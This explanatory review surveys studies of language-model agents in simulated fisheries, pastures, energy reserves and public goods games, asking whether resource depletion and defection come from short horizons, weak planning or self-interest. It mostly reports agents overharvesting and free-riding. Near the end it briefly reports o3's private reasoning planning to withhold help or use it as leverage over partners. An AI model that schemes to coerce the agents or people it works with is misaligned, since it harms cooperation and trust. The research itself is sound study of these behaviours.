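Piatti and colleagues suspected that agents failed to simulate the long-term effects of greedy harvesting, so they tried to make those effects obvious. They borrowed universalization, the practice in moral philosophy of judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. In the fishery, they told each agent that if everyone fished more than F tons, the lake's fish population would shrink the next month. F was the sustainable threshold f(t) for the current stock.

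The formal definition makes f(t) the group's total, 50 tons for a full lake, but the agents probably received each fisherman's share, 10 tons. The printed prompt for the river scenario uses 10. With the added sentence, each GPT-4-turbo agent caught exactly 120 tons in every fishery run, or 10 tons a month.

The table gives average survival in months for some of the models, without and with the sentence. (The rows for GPT-4-turbo again carry the label "GPT-4" in the paper.)

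| Model | Fishery, without / with | Pasture, without / with | Pollution, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 / 12.0 | 6.6 / 12.0 | 9.2 / 12.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 / 12.0 | 2.0 / 10.4 | 5.8 / 12.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 / 12.0 | 3.2 / 12.0 | 3.6 / 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 / 8.0 | 1.0 / 5.8 | 1.0 / 8.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 / 12.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 12.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 / 12.0 | 1.0 / 10.4 | 1.0 / 2.2 |
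| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 / 12.0 | 1.0 / 1.2 | 1.2 / 1.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |

Excluding the two cases that had already reached twelve months, average survival rose by 4 months and the average harvest per agent rose by 29 units. Both increases were statistically significant. Survival rose most in the fishery, by about 6 months, compared with 3.8 in the pasture and 3.1 in the pollution scenario.

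Curvo and colleagues also found that smaller models needed the sentence, but they tested it only in the fishery, partly because they believed the original study had done the same. Their replication therefore supports the effect in the scenario where it was already strongest, but leaves the much less consistent results for the pasture and the river untested.

### A number, a forecast or a norm

The universalization sentence gives agents a number they would otherwise have to calculate. It also includes a forecast that the stock will shrink if they exceed that number. The word "everyone" invites each agent to treat its own harvest as a rule for the whole group. This is a moral norm, although the sentence doesn't instruct agents to follow it.

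Stating the limit in the prompt may have given some models a number they couldn't reliably work out themselves. Claude 3 Haiku found the limit in 9% of the fishery questions and none of the pasture questions, even with the hint. With the number in its prompt, it survived for 12 months in the fishery and 10.4 months in the pasture.

Llama-3-70B could already calculate the number, so an inability to do so cannot be the explanation. Perhaps it did not attempt the calculation when choosing a harvest, or did not expect the other agents to limit theirs. The sentence may have prompted it to do the calculation, or given it a reason to harvest less.

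GPT-4o's results are the best evidence that the number itself matters. Its agents were already too cautious, so they had little need for a norm of restraint. When they received the sentence, their average catch over the year rose from 71 tons to 117, which suggests that they treated the number as a target.

Piatti and colleagues and Curvo and colleagues describe experiments only with the complete sentence, which cannot separate these explanations. An experimenter could do so by testing several versions on the same models. For a full lake, they might look like this:

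| Added sentence | Number | Forecast | "Everyone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone fishes more than 10 tons, the lake population will shrink next month. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If the average catch is more than 10 tons per fisherman, the lake population will shrink next month. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The reference figure for this month is 10 tons. | Yes | No | No |
| If the fishermen take too much, the lake population will shrink next month. | No | Yes | No |
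| Before choosing, consider what would happen if everyone chose the same amount as you. | No | No | Yes |

If the second version worked as well as the first, the appeal to "everyone" would be unnecessary. If the reference figure alone worked as well, agents would not need the forecast either. Testing the figure alone would be most informative with Llama-3-70B, which can calculate the limit itself. If it preserved the lake after reading only the figure, it had lacked a reason to calculate the limit or act on it, rather than the ability to do so.

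Another check would be to change the 10 tons in the sentence to a false figure, such as 15. If the agents then each took 15, they would be copying the figure without predicting the stock. The experimenter could also give the correct sentence to only one of the five agents. A shared number may help because each agent expects the others to stop at it too, and that benefit should mostly disappear if only one agent has it.

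### Telling agents to consider the future

In *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) tried to change how much weight agents give to the future, without giving them a harvest limit. They used a twelve-item psychological questionnaire that measures how much people consider the future consequences of their actions. Some agents received its five long-term statements, such as being willing to sacrifice immediate happiness for future outcomes, as a description of their character. Others received the seven short-term statements, and a baseline group was told only to earn as much as possible.

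Most of the experiments used Common Harvest, a game with two orchards. In the two-player version, each orchard holds up to five apples, and an agent can move to either orchard, collect an apple, or wait. At each step, an orchard's chance of growing another apple equals the fraction of its five apples that remain, so an orchard with four apples has an 80% chance and an empty one never recovers. Each collected apple is worth 5 points, and the game ends after 50 steps or when both orchards are empty.

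Nguyen and colleagues ran each condition 20 times with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The baseline agents depleted the orchards early, and agents with the short-term statements were even greedier. Agents with the long-term statements held back when apples ran low, either waiting for regrowth or checking the other orchard.

All these agents also received general advice, for example to avoid uncoordinated moves that might do irreversible damage. Among agents with the long-term statements, the advice raised Qwen's joint reward by 44 points, or almost nine apples, and delayed depletion by 10 steps. It raised Llama's reward by 31 points but delayed depletion by only 0.3 steps. The advice changed the baseline agents' rewards much less, raising Llama's by 8 points and lowering Qwen's by 1. The long-term statements thus improved rewards much more when agents also had this help with planning.

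Nguyen and colleagues then left the statements out of the prompt and changed the model's internal activity directly. They recorded the numbers the model computes internally as it reads long-term and short-term statements, and extracted the main direction in which the two sets differ. Adding this direction to the model's internal activity during play made it play more patiently, and subtracting it made it play more greedily.

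Agents also collected more apples as their patience increased, up to a moderate strength. Beyond that, Llama agents preserved the orchards for longer but earned less, because they left apples they could safely have collected. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that considering the future is not the same as making good strategic decisions. An agent can preserve a resource without an accurate forecast if it is reluctant to use it, so survival time alone is poor evidence of foresight.

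The method was also tested in five-player games similar to GovSim, using Llama-3-70B. With the direction taken from the questionnaire, groups lasted 7 rounds in the fishery, 9 in the pasture and 10 in the pollution scenario. With a direction taken from a simple pair of statements about preferring long-term or short-term benefits, they lasted 4, 2 and 2 rounds.

This is the model that could calculate GovSim's limit but always collapsed the resource in month 1. The intervention added no number or forecast, and the steered agents had the same prompt as the baseline agents, who used the resource less sustainably. The intervention must therefore have changed how the model used or valued information it already had. It may have made the model more patient, or more inclined to calculate the consequences before choosing. Nguyen and colleagues found that the steered agents mentioned sustainability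 more often in conversation, which fits both explanations.

### Agreeing on a rule

Agents might also preserve a resource by agreeing on a rule and keeping to it, even if few of them could predict what would happen otherwise. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a simulation in which agents receive no formula linking their actions to their payoffs. They choose how much effort to put into fishing, see what they catch, and must infer the rest. Each agent consumes a fixed amount per round and starves if it has none left. A run ends when the stock collapses, an agent starves, or 50 rounds have passed.

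In the full version, agents can punish each other at a cost to themselves. They also see how a few others have fared, so they can imitate the successful ones. Each round, they propose rules in ordinary language and vote on them. Gupta and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B with the imitation, the voting, or both removed. Groups lasted an average of 16.2 rounds with neither, 17.6 with imitation alone and 27.1 with voting alone. The reported overall average of 21.0 implies about 23 rounds for the full version, if all four versions had the same number of runs.

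Seeing other agents' results barely helped and may have weakened the effect of voting. This makes sense because, in a shared fishery, the agent with the best recent results may be the one that overfishes most. Voting helped even though the agents received no threshold or better description of how fish reproduce, which suggests that agents can preserve a resource without predicting its decline more accurately.

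Voting may still improve forecasts indirectly. Having to propose a rule gives an agent a reason to think about the stock, and the vote can spread one agent's good estimate to the whole group. The benefit of voting varied by model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups using the other two models averaged 32.3.

The survival measure further complicates the result because a group also fails if one agent starves from fishing too little. Groups that started with selfish attitudes and had only the vote lasted longest, at 38.2 rounds, but some of that advantage may have come from avoiding starvation rather than preserving more fish.

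In a 2026 variant of GovSim, agents write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* describes fisheries that can barely support all five agents, or cannot support them through fishing alone. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including laws that removed members, and then voted them down. They apparently understood the danger well enough to draft a remedy, so better forecasting alone would not have saved them. An agent may also foresee the collapse and still object to expelling someone to prevent it, so the votes do not necessarily show a failure of planning.

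## Depletion compared with what patient and impatient planners would do

Agents that exhaust a shared stock may have misjudged how it regrows, or they may have understood this but cared too little about later rounds. Researchers can investigate by comparing the agents' behaviour with what planners would do with the same stock if they knew the regrowth rule exactly and valued the future to a stated degree. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Draining the Energy Commons* and concluded that groups of language-model agents behave like impatient optimisers.

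### Four electricity users and one reserve

Each run has four agents, all copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3). By day, each agent produces 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) more electricity than it uses, which it can store in its own battery or contribute to a shared reserve. At night it needs 10 kWh, but it can curtail, or switch off, up to 3 kWh of that demand. The battery covers what it can, and the agent can request the rest from the reserve. If the requests add up to more than the reserve holds, every agent gets the same fraction of its request and has to buy the missing electricity from the grid at a high price. The researchers call this purchased electricity fallback.

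An agent that stores its whole surplus and curtails nothing is 2.75 kWh short each night, so four such agents need 11 kWh from the reserve. (On the first night they need only 1 kWh, because the batteries start with some charge.)

The researchers prompt each agent to maintain its own service "for as long as the run lasts". The prompt includes a warning that heavy use lowers the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate or to preserve the reserve. The agents cannot communicate. A run lasts 24 rounds, but the researchers hid this number from the agents, so a known last round cannot explain the agents' behavior.

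The reserve starts at 30 kWh and can hold 60. It refills each day according to the logistic equation, a standard model of populations that grow slowly when they are very small or near their limit:

regrowth = *r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*)

*S* is the amount in the reserve, *K* is its capacity, and *r* sets the speed of regrowth. With *r* = 0.611, a reserve of 30 kWh gains 9.17 kWh, a reserve of 10 or 50 kWh gains 5.09 kWh, and an empty or full one gains nothing. Regrowth is greatest when the reserve is half full, where it equals *rK*/4. Drawing down a reserve that is more than half full speeds up regrowth, which slows the decline, but once it is less than half full, each further withdrawal slows regrowth and the decline accelerates. Heavy use and deep discharge also reduce *K* by a few kWh over a run.

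Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied *r* to change the ratio of demand to peak regrowth. Demand stayed at 11 kWh, while peak regrowth was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh, giving ratios of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. At the last two ratios, agents who meet all their demand from the reserve eventually drain it, but they can prevent this by curtailing a little.

The main outcome is the reserve gap, which is the average score over the 24 rounds. Each round's score is how far the reserve at the end of the night is below the level at which it regrows most, as a fraction of that level. If that level is 30 kWh, a reserve of 15 kWh scores 0.5. An empty reserve scores 1, and a reserve at or above the level scores 0.

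### The reserve drains when demand exceeds peak regrowth

The table gives the average reserve gap over ten runs per condition. In the fast-renewal condition, the researchers raised *r* to 0.90 and demand to 16.2 kWh, which keeps the ratio at 1.2. In the high-effort condition, they repeated the ordinary 1.2 condition with the models set to reason more before answering.

| Model | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 | 1.2, fast renewal | 1.2, high effort |
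|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 | 0.581 |

For every model, each of the ten runs at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than any of the ten at 1.0, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The average reserve took 8 to 12 rounds at 1.1, and 5 to 7 rounds at 1.2, to fall below the level at which it regrows fastest. In 29 of the 30 ordinary runs at 1.2, the reserve became practically empty, on average in round 14 for Grok, round 17 for Gemini and round 20 for GPT. An empty reserve refills only if agents contribute to it, and no group restored its reserve.

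Depletion hurt the agents themselves. The groups bought more fallback energy on average at a ratio of 1.2 than at 1.0: 17 kWh compared with 1.3 for GPT, 40 compared with 6.5 for Gemini, and 28 compared with 0.5 for Grok. They bought more than 93% of it in the second half of the run. The reserve also lost 5 to 7 kWh of capacity.

Preserving the reserve would have left the Gemini and Grok groups better off, even within the 24 rounds. By the study's equations, four agents at a ratio of 1.2 could have kept the reserve at the level where it regrows most by curtailing a combined 37 kWh or so over the whole run, or a little under 2 kWh a night once restraint became necessary. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues count a curtailed kWh as half as bad as a kWh of fallback, so this restraint would have been as bad as about 19 kWh of fallback. The Gemini and Grok groups each did worse than that from fallback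 alone.

### Planners with different discount factors

To compute what planners would do, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each round as the negative of fallback plus half of curtailment. They then multiplied each score by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every round it lay in the future, so a lower factor means less patience. With a factor of 0.95, a payoff ten rounds away counts for 60% of its value and one twenty rounds away for 36%. With 0.90, these weights fall to 35% and 12%.

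A common way to turn a discount factor γ into a length of time is the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). *POMRL* (2022), a machine-learning paper, uses this formula. The horizon is 20 rounds for γ = 0.95 and 10 rounds for γ = 0.90. These horizons are rough because the weight on later rounds shrinks gradually and never reaches zero.

The researchers computed two benchmarks. In one, a single planner maximises the four agents' combined score by choosing one policy that they all follow. In the other, four self-interested planners each maximise their own score, given what the other three do. The table gives the reserve gap for the self-interested planners.

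| Condition | γ = 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1.1 | 0.356 | 0.211 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ratio 1.2 | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.326 | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ratio 1.2, fast renewal | 0.193 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The single planner had no gap at a discount factor of 0.95. At 0.90, its only gap was 0.021, under fast renewal. The groups could therefore have avoided depletion with the actions they had. A ten-round horizon also doesn't cause much depletion by itself in these calculations. The large gaps appear when planners are both fairly impatient and self-interested.

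At both scarce ratios, GPT's gaps fall between those of planners with discount factors of 0.91 and 0.92, and Gemini's fall between those at 0.90 and 0.91. Grok's are close to those at 0.90. This agreement across two conditions is the best evidence that the groups act like impatient optimisers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the phrase to describe how the reserve declined, and do not claim to have measured a discount factor inside the models. They acknowledge that limited planning, a partial understanding of regrowth, or a failure to coordinate could have produced the same decline.

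### Meeting tonight's demand without a forecast

A much simpler agent matches Grok's results better than the impatient planners do. It stores its whole surplus, curtails nothing, and requests whatever its battery cannot cover that night. It does not forecast the reserve or weigh the future against the present. The table compares the reserve gap this agent produces under the study's equations with Grok's results and those of the self-interested planners.

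| | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 | 1.2, fast renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 |
| Agents that meet tonight's demand | 0 | about 0.355 | about 0.58 | about 0.716 |
| Self-interested planners, γ = 0.90 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |

The requests also match the rule. At a ratio of 1.2, Grok's groups requested an average of 1.11 times peak regrowth over the first twelve rounds, the same average the rule gives.

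Under the ordinary scarce conditions, the rule and the planners with a discount factor of 0.90 have nearly the same gaps, which suggests that these planners do not hold back there either. Under fast renewal the gaps differ because the planners mostly preserve the reserve. Grok's groups did not, and neither did the GPT and Gemini groups, whose gaps of 0.630 are also far above 0.193. A discount factor that fits a model in the first two conditions therefore does not fit it under fast renewal.

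This does not rule out more extreme impatience. A planner that gave later rounds no weight would also meet tonight's demand in full, since fallback and curtailment lower its score immediately. Its requests would be identical to those of an agent that never thought about the next round, so we cannot tell from the path of the reserve whether an agent disregards the future or fails to predict it.

The same rule preserves the reserve at ratios of 0.8 and 1.0, where regrowth can keep up with demand for the whole run. The results at those ratios show that the prompt does not make agents drain every reserve they are given, but they are not evidence that the agents held back.

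Grok's agents changed course once the reserve was empty. From then on, four agents that curtailed nothing would have needed 11 kWh of fallback every night, or about 112 kWh by the end of the run. Grok's groups bought 28 kWh. They must have met the rest of the shortfall by curtailing demand, mostly after the reserve ran out, since curtailing earlier would have made it last longer. The agents were willing to curtail once there was a shortage, but by then it was too late to save the reserve. This looks more like reacting to the current meter reading than carrying out a plan, though an agent with no concern for later rounds would do the same.

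GPT and Gemini drained the reserve less than the rule would have. GPT's early requests averaged 1.04 times peak regrowth, about 6% below the rule. Gemini's averaged 1.48 times peak regrowth, well above the rule, yet its reserve lasted longer than Grok's. This is probably because Gemini's agents contributed some of their daytime surplus to the reserve and then requested it back at night. If so, their requests overstate how much they took, net of contributions.

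Gemini was also the only model that clearly improved with more reasoning. Its gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, while the changes for GPT and Grok were small enough to be due to chance. Gemini's instructions and payoffs were the same at both settings, so weak planning probably accounts for much of its depletion at low effort. Longer reasoning may also have led it to value later service more. Even at high effort, all three models' average reserves fell below the level where regrowth is greatest.

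### What the planners knew and the agents did not

The computed planners have the exact equations, while the agents had a description in words, which said that more energy flows in when the reserve has room and none when it is full. A reader could easily conclude that the reserve refills fastest when it is nearly empty, but below the halfway level, inflow slows as the reserve falls. An agent with this mistaken belief would expect a falling reserve to recover by itself, even if it planned carefully.

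The agents could not use earlier rounds to correct the mistake. Each prompt gave the current reserve level and that day's expected inflow but no earlier values, so an agent could not notice that both were falling. The prompts also left out what the other agents had contributed or withdrawn in the past. An agent could still have detected the problem in the first round, because the prompt showed that all four agents had the same role. If each was short by 2.75 kWh, together they needed 11 kWh a night, more than the expected inflow of 9.17 kWh.

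People also overuse stocks when they have no rivals. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, each had exclusive rights to a simulated fish stock. On average, they built up 60% too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level. The study's subtitle, "Misperceptions of Bioeconomics", suggests that they did this because they misunderstood the stock. The energy agents had more reason to misunderstand their resource than these people did, because they had no record to learn from.

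Hiding the history also removed a way to cooperate. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) analysed a shared fishery in which players can base their harvests on what happened earlier, for example by threatening to take more if another player overfishes. It derived conditions under which such strategies lead to an efficient outcome. The energy agents could respond to a low reserve, but they could not tell whether someone had caused it by taking too much, so they had no basis for such a threat.

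### Patient rivals can look impatient

The fishery that Cave studied comes from Levhari and Mirman's *The Great Fish War* (1980), which models two parties harvesting the same fish population, each taking the other's actions into account. The model illustrates why a discount factor inferred from overuse can be badly wrong.

In a simple version, the stock is a number between 0 and 1, and whatever remains after the harvest grows to its square root by the next round, so 0.25 becomes 0.5. Each party's payoff is the logarithm of its catch, which means an extra fish adds more when the catch is small. Both parties discount future payoffs by a factor of γ per round. A single manager acting for both would leave a fraction *s* = γ/2 of the stock each round. Two rivals leave only *s*/(2 − *s*), because each expects the other to take part of whatever it leaves.

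With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the manager leaves 47.5% of the stock and the rivals leave 31.1%. A manager would leave only 31.1% if its discount factor were about 0.62. Anyone who compared the rivals with a single manager would therefore estimate their effective horizon at fewer than 3 rounds, when it is actually 20.

The self-interested benchmark in the energy study only partly accounts for rivalry. Each planner must choose a constant policy, which fixes for every round the share of surplus it contributes, the share of demand it curtails and the share of its remaining need it requests. If one planner holds back, the others do not respond to the fuller reserve by taking more. In Levhari and Mirman's model, rivals take more when more fish remain, which discourages each from leaving fish behind.

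Constant policies also make depletion look more costly than it has to be. A planner that curtails nothing at the start can never start curtailing, so it must rely on fallback indefinitely once the reserve runs out. The Grok agents switched to curtailment, which has half the cost of fallback in the researchers' scoring. Both restrictions probably make the benchmark planners more protective of the reserve than flexible self-interested planners would be. Four patient, competent rivals might therefore drain it even with a factor of 0.95, and the zero gaps in the table do not rule this out.

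*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a version of GovSim's fishery built for simple learning programs instead of language models. The best policy for all agents to share preserved the lake for twelve months, with an equal catch of 120 tons each. Agents that each learned from their own catches, without modelling the others, emptied it in the first month. Both outcomes came from the same degree of patience, a discount factor of 0.9. Part of the difference may be due to poor learning, because these learners treat the other agents as a fixed part of the environment when the others are learning too.

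### A guessed ending and an uncertain model

Uncertainty about how long the run will last can also resemble impatience. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, explain that a constant discount factor is equivalent to a constant chance, each round, that the future payoff will still be available. An agent that values every round equally but thinks the run has a 10% chance of ending after each one should plan exactly like an agent with a discount factor of 0.90. The energy agents knew the run would end but had to guess when. If they guessed about ten rounds, some neglect of later service was reasonable, and it came from that guess rather than from a lack of concern for the future.

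A short horizon can even help a planner whose model of the environment is unreliable. Forecasts become less accurate further ahead, so a planner with little data may do better by giving distant rounds less weight. In *POMRL*, the best effective horizon grows longer as the planner gets more data. Planning badly and planning only a short way ahead are therefore partly linked faults in agents that do not know how their reserve regrows.

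### Asking models about delayed rewards

A more direct way to measure patience is to offer a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Such tests give little reason to assign a language model a fixed discount factor. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes one that varied the sums and the delays. A consistent chooser should become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grows, but most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern.

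In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), small language models discounted delayed money three to eight times less steeply than people, so they were unusually patient by that measure. But this preference was unstable. When prompted to reason step by step, a model with 4 billion parameters favoured immediate rewards more, while one with 8 billion became more patient.

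Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, given a deadline for receiving the money. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller payment could meet it, but the small model they studied most closely still picked the later one about half the time. GPT-5.4 Mini, which also played in the energy study, was among the models that answered coherently in 95% to 100% of cases. It can evidently take a stated deadline into account, so its groups are unlikely to have drained the reserve because of a general inability to reason about time. But the models choosing between payments were told both dates, whereas the energy agents had to work out when the reserve would run out.

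## What more reasoning does to defection and to depletion

Researchers can vary how long many current models reason before answering, which gives them a way to separate the effects of short horizons from those of weak planning. If a self-interested agent gets better at working out consequences but keeps the same goals, it should stop emptying a shared stock in the first rounds, because it would lose most of its own income in an early collapse. It should also defect more often in an announced last round, because it is more likely to notice that nobody can retaliate. If both changes appeared in the same model, weak planning would explain the early depletion and the known horizon would explain the last-round defection.

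More reasoning might instead change what the agent wants, and the table shows how the results would then differ.

| Effect of more reasoning on the agent | Early depletion | Defection in an announced last round | Defection in early rounds, with the end unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans better, with the same self-interested aims | Falls | Rises | Depends on whether others would retaliate |
| Cares less about others | Stays the same or rises | Rises | Rises |

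Last-round defection rises in both rows, so a rise is weak evidence unless depletion also falls or cooperation in earlier rounds at least holds steady.

### Choosing a group with or without punishment

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a public goods game that economists ran with people in 2006. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members. Only members of one group, the sanctioning institution, can then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent gives the recipient 1 token as a reward or takes away 3 as a punishment.

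In a group of seven, each contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to the giver. Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. The agents see what everyone did in the last five rounds, but the program reshuffles the agents' numbers every round, so they cannot retaliate against a particular agent for its earlier choices.

The table gives averages over five runs, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which had one run each.

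| Model | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or fewer (%) | Chose the sanctioning institution (%) | Payoff per round | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 | 100 | 46.8 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 | 59 | 41.4 | Increasingly cooperative |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 98 | 45.7 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 98 | 48.1 | Increasingly cooperative |
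| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30 | 70 | 37.0 | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 100 | 41.5 | No change |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 | 43 | 43.7 | No change |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 | 48 | 43.5 | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 | 28 | 39.8 | Increasingly defecting |

The four conventional models at the top always gave more than 5 tokens, and Llama gave slightly more than the 18.3 tokens people gave in the 2006 experiment. People enforced cooperation mostly with punishments, while all the models used rewards more.

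Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write in their subtitle that reasoning models "become free-riders", which describes o1-mini well. They follow one o1-mini agent through its written reasons. In round 1, it joined the sanctioning institution, contributed 10 tokens and lost about 11 after other agents punished it. In round 2, it moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing, reasoning that nobody there could enforce cooperation. It was still contributing nothing in round 10. Because the agent began free-riding right after it was punished, 13 rounds before the end, its behavior has little to do with the last round.

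It is harder to say whether o1-mini planned badly. Its groups earned slightly less than they would have if nobody had ever contributed or punished anyone. But within a round, an agent in a sanction-free group of two or more always earns more by keeping its tokens, and because the agents' numbers were reshuffled, it could not build a reputation. o1-mini's argument for keeping its tokens was therefore sound within a single round, and the groups lost out because all seven agents accepted it.

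An o3-mini agent at medium effort gave exactly 10 tokens in every round. In round 15, it explained that giving another 10 would maintain the cooperative norm, and it did not mention that the game was ending. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues remark on this omission, but the prompts they print include the current round number and not the total. If the agents never learned the total, o3-mini could not have known that round 15 was the last. An o1-preview agent argued for giving 20 tokens in round 15 and then gave 10. This looks a little like an endgame effect, but that agent may not have known the total either.

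Differences between the reasoning and conventional models may also reflect which company made them, since all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and the conventional ones came from three companies. The prompts asked every model to write out its reasons before choosing a contribution, so the conventional models also reasoned, though less.

Some of the cooperation may have come from poor reasoning. A Llama agent justified a contribution of 20 tokens by saying that it would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". This is wrong within the round, because a higher contribution lowers the giver's own payoff, though the agent added that generosity might earn it rewards later. An agent that misjudges its own interest tends to take too much from a fishery, but in a public goods game the same kind of mistake can lead it to contribute more. Correcting the mistake would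 then reduce depletion in the fishery and contributions in the public goods game, without changing what the agent cares about.

### Reasoning that supplies a goal

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) added reasoning to a single model, GPT-4o. In their public goods game, four players each have 100 points and either keep or contribute all of them. The program doubles the contributions and splits them equally, so each player who contributes loses 50 points and gives the other three 50 each. Without extra reasoning, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When Li and Shirado required it to list five or six reasoning steps first, its cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

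If the game is played only once, a self-interested player should keep the points, just as it should in a last round. Better planning could therefore explain the decline. However, the prompt gave the model no goal and described future interaction as uncertain, so the model had to decide for itself that only its own points in this round mattered. In one five-step example, GPT-4o's last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, an aim that was not in its instructions. The request to reflect has a different weakness, since a model may take it as a hint that its first answer was wrong.

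Li and Shirado also compared four conventional models with reasoning counterparts. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. The last column comes from the dictator game, in which the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has no say.

| Conventional / reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Points given away as dictator |
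|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 | 49.6 / 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / its Thinking version | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 | 47.3 / 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 | 48.8 / 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 | 41.0 / 32.1 |

Only the last row compares a model with itself, and its drops in the public goods game are by far the smallest. The much larger gaps for OpenAI and Google could come mostly from other things the reasoning models learned in training, besides how to think for longer.

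The dictator results matter most for the prediction. A dictator has almost nothing to plan, because the partner cannot respond and the choice alone determines the points. Claude still gave away 9 points fewer with thinking on. Extra reasoning therefore seems to affect how generous a model is, as well as how well it foresees consequences, so any rise in last-round defection might come partly from reduced generosity.

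Li and Shirado then had GPT-4o and o1 play the public goods game for ten rounds in groups of four. They didn't tell the models the number of rounds, to avoid an endgame effect. All-o1 groups cooperated only about 20% of the time from the first round on, so a known ending cannot explain their low cooperation. Over the ten rounds, groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points and groups of o1 earned 740. These figures seem to be each group's combined gain over what its members would have had if they had all kept everything, which could be at most 4,000 points.

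In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. GPT-4o became less cooperative alongside o1, while o1 became more cooperative alongside GPT-4o, which a model that simply defected by default would not have done.

### Newer reasoning models

Last-round defection does rise between model generations, as predicted. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, some generous and some exploitative. Three older models that do not reason at length (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) mostly played the last round as they had played the earlier ones. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection in the last round. GPT-5's defection in round 10 and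 the split that Affonso found between Claude and Gemini models are consistent with this.

de Melo and colleagues included a useful check, the harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. The newer models cooperated almost every time, which the older ones did not. The newer models had evidently not just become more inclined to defect. They were better at finding the action that paid, and in an announced last round that action is defection. But the researchers caution that the two generations also differ in training data, size and safety tuning, so the improvement may not come from longer reasoning.

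Reasoning models also differ from each other when they lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines the private thoughts that agents wrote before acting in this setting. For OpenAI's o3, 39.3% of these thoughts included plans to withhold help or use it as leverage. The figure was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, and for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1-mini had almost no such thoughts (0.3%) but still did poorly because it was not competent at the task. A low cooperation score can therefore result from unwillingness to help or from incompetence, and the amount of reasoning does not determine which.

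### One model at several settings

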